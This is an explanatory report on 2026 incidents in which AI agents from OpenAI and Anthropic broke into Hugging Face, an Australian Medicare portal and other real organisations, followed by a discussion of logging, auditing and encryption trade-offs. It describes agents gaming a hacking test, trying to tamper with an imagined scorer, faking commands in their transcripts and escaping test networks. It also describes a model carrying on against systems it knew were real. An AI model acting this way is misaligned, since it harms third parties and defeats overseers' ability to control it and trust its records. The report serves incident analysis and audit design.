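The best evidence from 2026 is about AI agents, because their developers published detailed accounts of three sets of break-ins. OpenAI says its agents ran their own commands on 41 production machines at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. An OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines for skin conditions got around blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

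The third set, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Three Claude models were told that their test network had no internet connection. It did have one, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian dates from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

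| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's test breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 11 July, with related activity from 8 May | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | April, for the earliest |
| Developer discovered it | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Records that revealed it | A security alert, then stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's | A review of "billions" of training and test runs | Transcripts of 141,006 test runs |
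| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July, though it reached only two of the three |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 23 September, by the prime minister | 30 July |
| Time from start to discovery | 9 days | Up to 55 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |

If the companies had deleted these records after 30 days, the period Anthropic chose for customers' conversations, OpenAI would still have had the records of the Hugging Face attack, but not of the agents' first message board in May. By 12 August, OpenAI's records would have gone back only to 13 July, 25 days after the Medicare breach. On 24 July, Anthropic's records would have gone back only to 24 June, so Anthropic would have lost the April transcripts.

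However, these were the laboratories' own training and test records, and no customer had asked the laboratories to delete them. The delays are a good reason to keep test records for at least several months, but they don't show that a provider needs to keep a bank's conversations that long.

Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the day it started looking and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so storage wasn't the main cause of delay either. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier.

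OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, a store of software packages. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store. The next day, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the store offline, then closed the routes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and within two days agents had found another way out.

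Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the managers responsible for responding to incidents didn't yet understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI's monitoring had detected the misuse, but the people who received the alerts misjudged it.

### Agents that thought someone was checking

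The hacking test asked each agent to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting one specified software flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. METR reports that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without exploiting the flaw.

The agents avoided submitting the calculated flags because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check. The imagined audit deterred the simplest form of cheating, but the agents then looked for ways to defeat it. Hundreds of them worked on replacing the target software, altering their transcripts or tampering with the scorer. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn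 how the scorer worked.

These agents treated the audit as another obstacle to passing the test, whereas an employee who expects an audit may decide that cheating isn't worth the risk. One incident doesn't establish how agents in general respond to monitoring, especially since models may behave differently when a task looks like a test.

The agents also damaged some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no successful deletion but couldn't rule one out, partly because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored it. If OpenAI had sent hashes of the records to an outside witness as the agents worked, investigators could have detected later changes,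 but not commands faked as they were recorded.

When the records survive, they can show more than which agent acted. Anthropic's transcripts include the models' reasoning, and the three models behaved quite differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched its fictional target's name. In all four runs it recognised that the systems were real, but it carried on, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
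- Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

These cases would have looked much the same in a plain list of network connections. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It was discussing an outside review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

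### More text than anyone can read

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood examined were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, the set held 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 65 years to read them all. AI agents could in principle process them in less than seven minutes at the highest speed OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute.

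The agents then wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators also struggled to check. One agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review that account, it suggested that the problem might have been overstated, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

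Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, as writing that the AI tools' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

A tool that flags suspicious transcripts can help detect misuse even if it is often wrong, because a person can check each flag. But an investigator has to read the original record before attributing misuse to a particular agent, employee or customer.

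### When the provider holds the evidence

The Medicare case shows how much victims may depend on the provider that harmed them. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, which runs the portal. The email went to a public address for security tips, which the agency checked once a day, and staff saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 89 days after the breach.

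The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September and rated the incident "low impact". Ten days later, OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI now said the model had retrieved credentials. An agency that relied on the first account would have had little reason to replace the credentials.

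OpenAI may have learned more as its review continued. But even an honest provider can misread its own logs, so a victim needs the relevant records as well as the provider's summary. OpenAI had offered supporting evidence in its first email, and the agency also searched its own logs.

The public had even less information. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incident reports, none of them about Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework puts incidents affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". Waiting until the owner has fixed a flaw before telling the public is reasonable, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the owner.

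Victims' own records are the best check on a provider. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account OpenAI's agents used. But the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and might never have known if Anthropic had kept quiet. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

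Repair after a breach often helps others besides the original victim. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*, OpenAI promised Australia technical help, credits for cyber defence and a task force with independent Australian expertise. These measures may prevent future breaches, but they can't recover a file that an agent has already copied.

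### The harm that auditing can do

Every stored log adds to what a thief can steal. If the bank keeps its agent's conversations for 30 days, a thief who gets in can take about a million of them, or about 12 million if the bank keeps them for a year. AI companies can also expose private files by mistake. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes how a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public in March 2026. The files weren't customers' conversations, but a similar mistake could expose a log.

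Records of an attack can also help the next attacker. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents in a separate test regained administrator access using a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in readable storage. Investigators need to preserve such material in storage that no agent can reach.

Courts can demand whatever records a company has kept. For example, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Monitoring can also expand beyond its original purpose. With a short change to its instructions, software that searches the bank's conversations for planned cyberattacks could search for employees who talk to journalists or want to form a union. The log would record each search, but that helps the employees only if someone independent reads it and can object.

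People may also hold back if they think someone is reading. A customer with gambling debts may leave them out when she asks the bank's agent for advice, and so get worse advice. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013, even though the articles remained legal to read.

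A weak audit can also do harm by making people less careful. METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 examined whether the model could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide points out that the review's summary explicitly excludes whether the model follows its intended goals. A customer who hears only that METR reviewed the model may assume it passed a general safety check. The risk grows when a company influences who investigates it and what they examine. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation of OpenAI wouldn't give the company the final say on much of what the assessors study.

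### The dispute over encrypted messages

Governments and cryptographers have argued since the 1990s about whether investigators should have special access to encrypted communications. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold part of the key to every device, and with legal authority they could combine the parts and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. The plan failed within a few years.

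Supporters of special access argue that courts have long authorised searches of homes and phone lines, and that encryption shouldn't put evidence of serious crimes out of reach. *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by fifteen security specialists including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, sets out the main objections. It argues that special access makes systems more complicated and therefore easier to break, that it concentrates valuable keys in a few places, and that once one government has it, others will demand it too.

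Past intrusions give the critics some support. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Greece used the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US officials said Chinese hackers had broken into several American phone companies and copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

These arguments apply fully to a service like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which is designed so that even its operator can't read a request. An extra key for auditors would create a way to read requests that doesn't exist now. The arrangement in which any two of the bank, the provider and an auditor can open a conversation has the same problem. It resembles the Clipper chip's divided key, and an auditor who held keys for hundreds of banks would be an obvious target for attackers.

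They apply less to an ordinary AI service, because the provider's computers already process every request as plain text. The dispute there is mostly about how long the provider keeps the text and who may read it.

Critics of special access also say that criminals will switch to another encrypted app. Attackers can similarly download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer that no provider monitors. But while a free messaging app can be as good as the one it replaces, an attacker who needs the most capable closed models has to send requests to their providers. Monitoring those models could therefore catch some attackers, as long as open models remain weaker.

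Most of the records behind the 2026 discoveries fall outside the dispute. Nobody had to open a customer's private conversation to find that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations. A law could require laboratories to keep and share records of their own test agents without weakening anyone's encryption. The law would still need to protect the victims, whose passwords and data may appear in the transcripts.

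### Watching the auditor

An auditor with access to the bank's conversations could sell them, look up a former partner, or ignore a violation to keep a client. The first safeguard is to log the auditor's access in a system the auditor doesn't control, writing each entry before the conversation opens, and to have someone read that log. The bank could also plant a few invented conversations about well-known people, which nobody would need for a genuine investigation, and question any auditor who opens one.

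Two-person approval makes misuse harder for a lone wrongdoer. If one auditor in 50 would abuse access, and a computer pairs auditors at random, about one pair in 2,500 would consist of two abusers. This protection disappears if auditors can choose a friendly colleague, or if the second person approves 200 requests a day without reading them. The second approver should ideally work for a different organisation.

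Limiting an auditor's access to a specific purpose reduces what they can do with it. An auditor investigating payments might receive access only to conversations that led to a payment, under a numbered case that expires after two weeks. The software would refuse a search by customer name unless the case required one. A limit that is too strict can hide a wider problem, so the auditor needs a way to ask an independent body for more access and the right to report a refusal.

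Rotating auditors guards against the loyalty that can make them less willing to criticise a long-standing client. US law, for example, makes the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit step down after five years. The AI industry has few qualified evaluators, and a new team may need weeks to learn a company's systems, so frequent changes could make audits shallower. Replacing part of the team each year would keep some of that knowledge, but the evaluation firm would still have an interest in keeping the client.

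Someone also has to audit the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A similar body for AI could repeat a random tenth of audits and compare the results. It could also plant ten known violations in the bank's test records without telling the auditor where they are. If the auditor found only two, the bank's customers would have little reason to trust a clean report. The inspectors would also need access to confidential material, but they could work from a small sample and send their own log to a court or a legislature.
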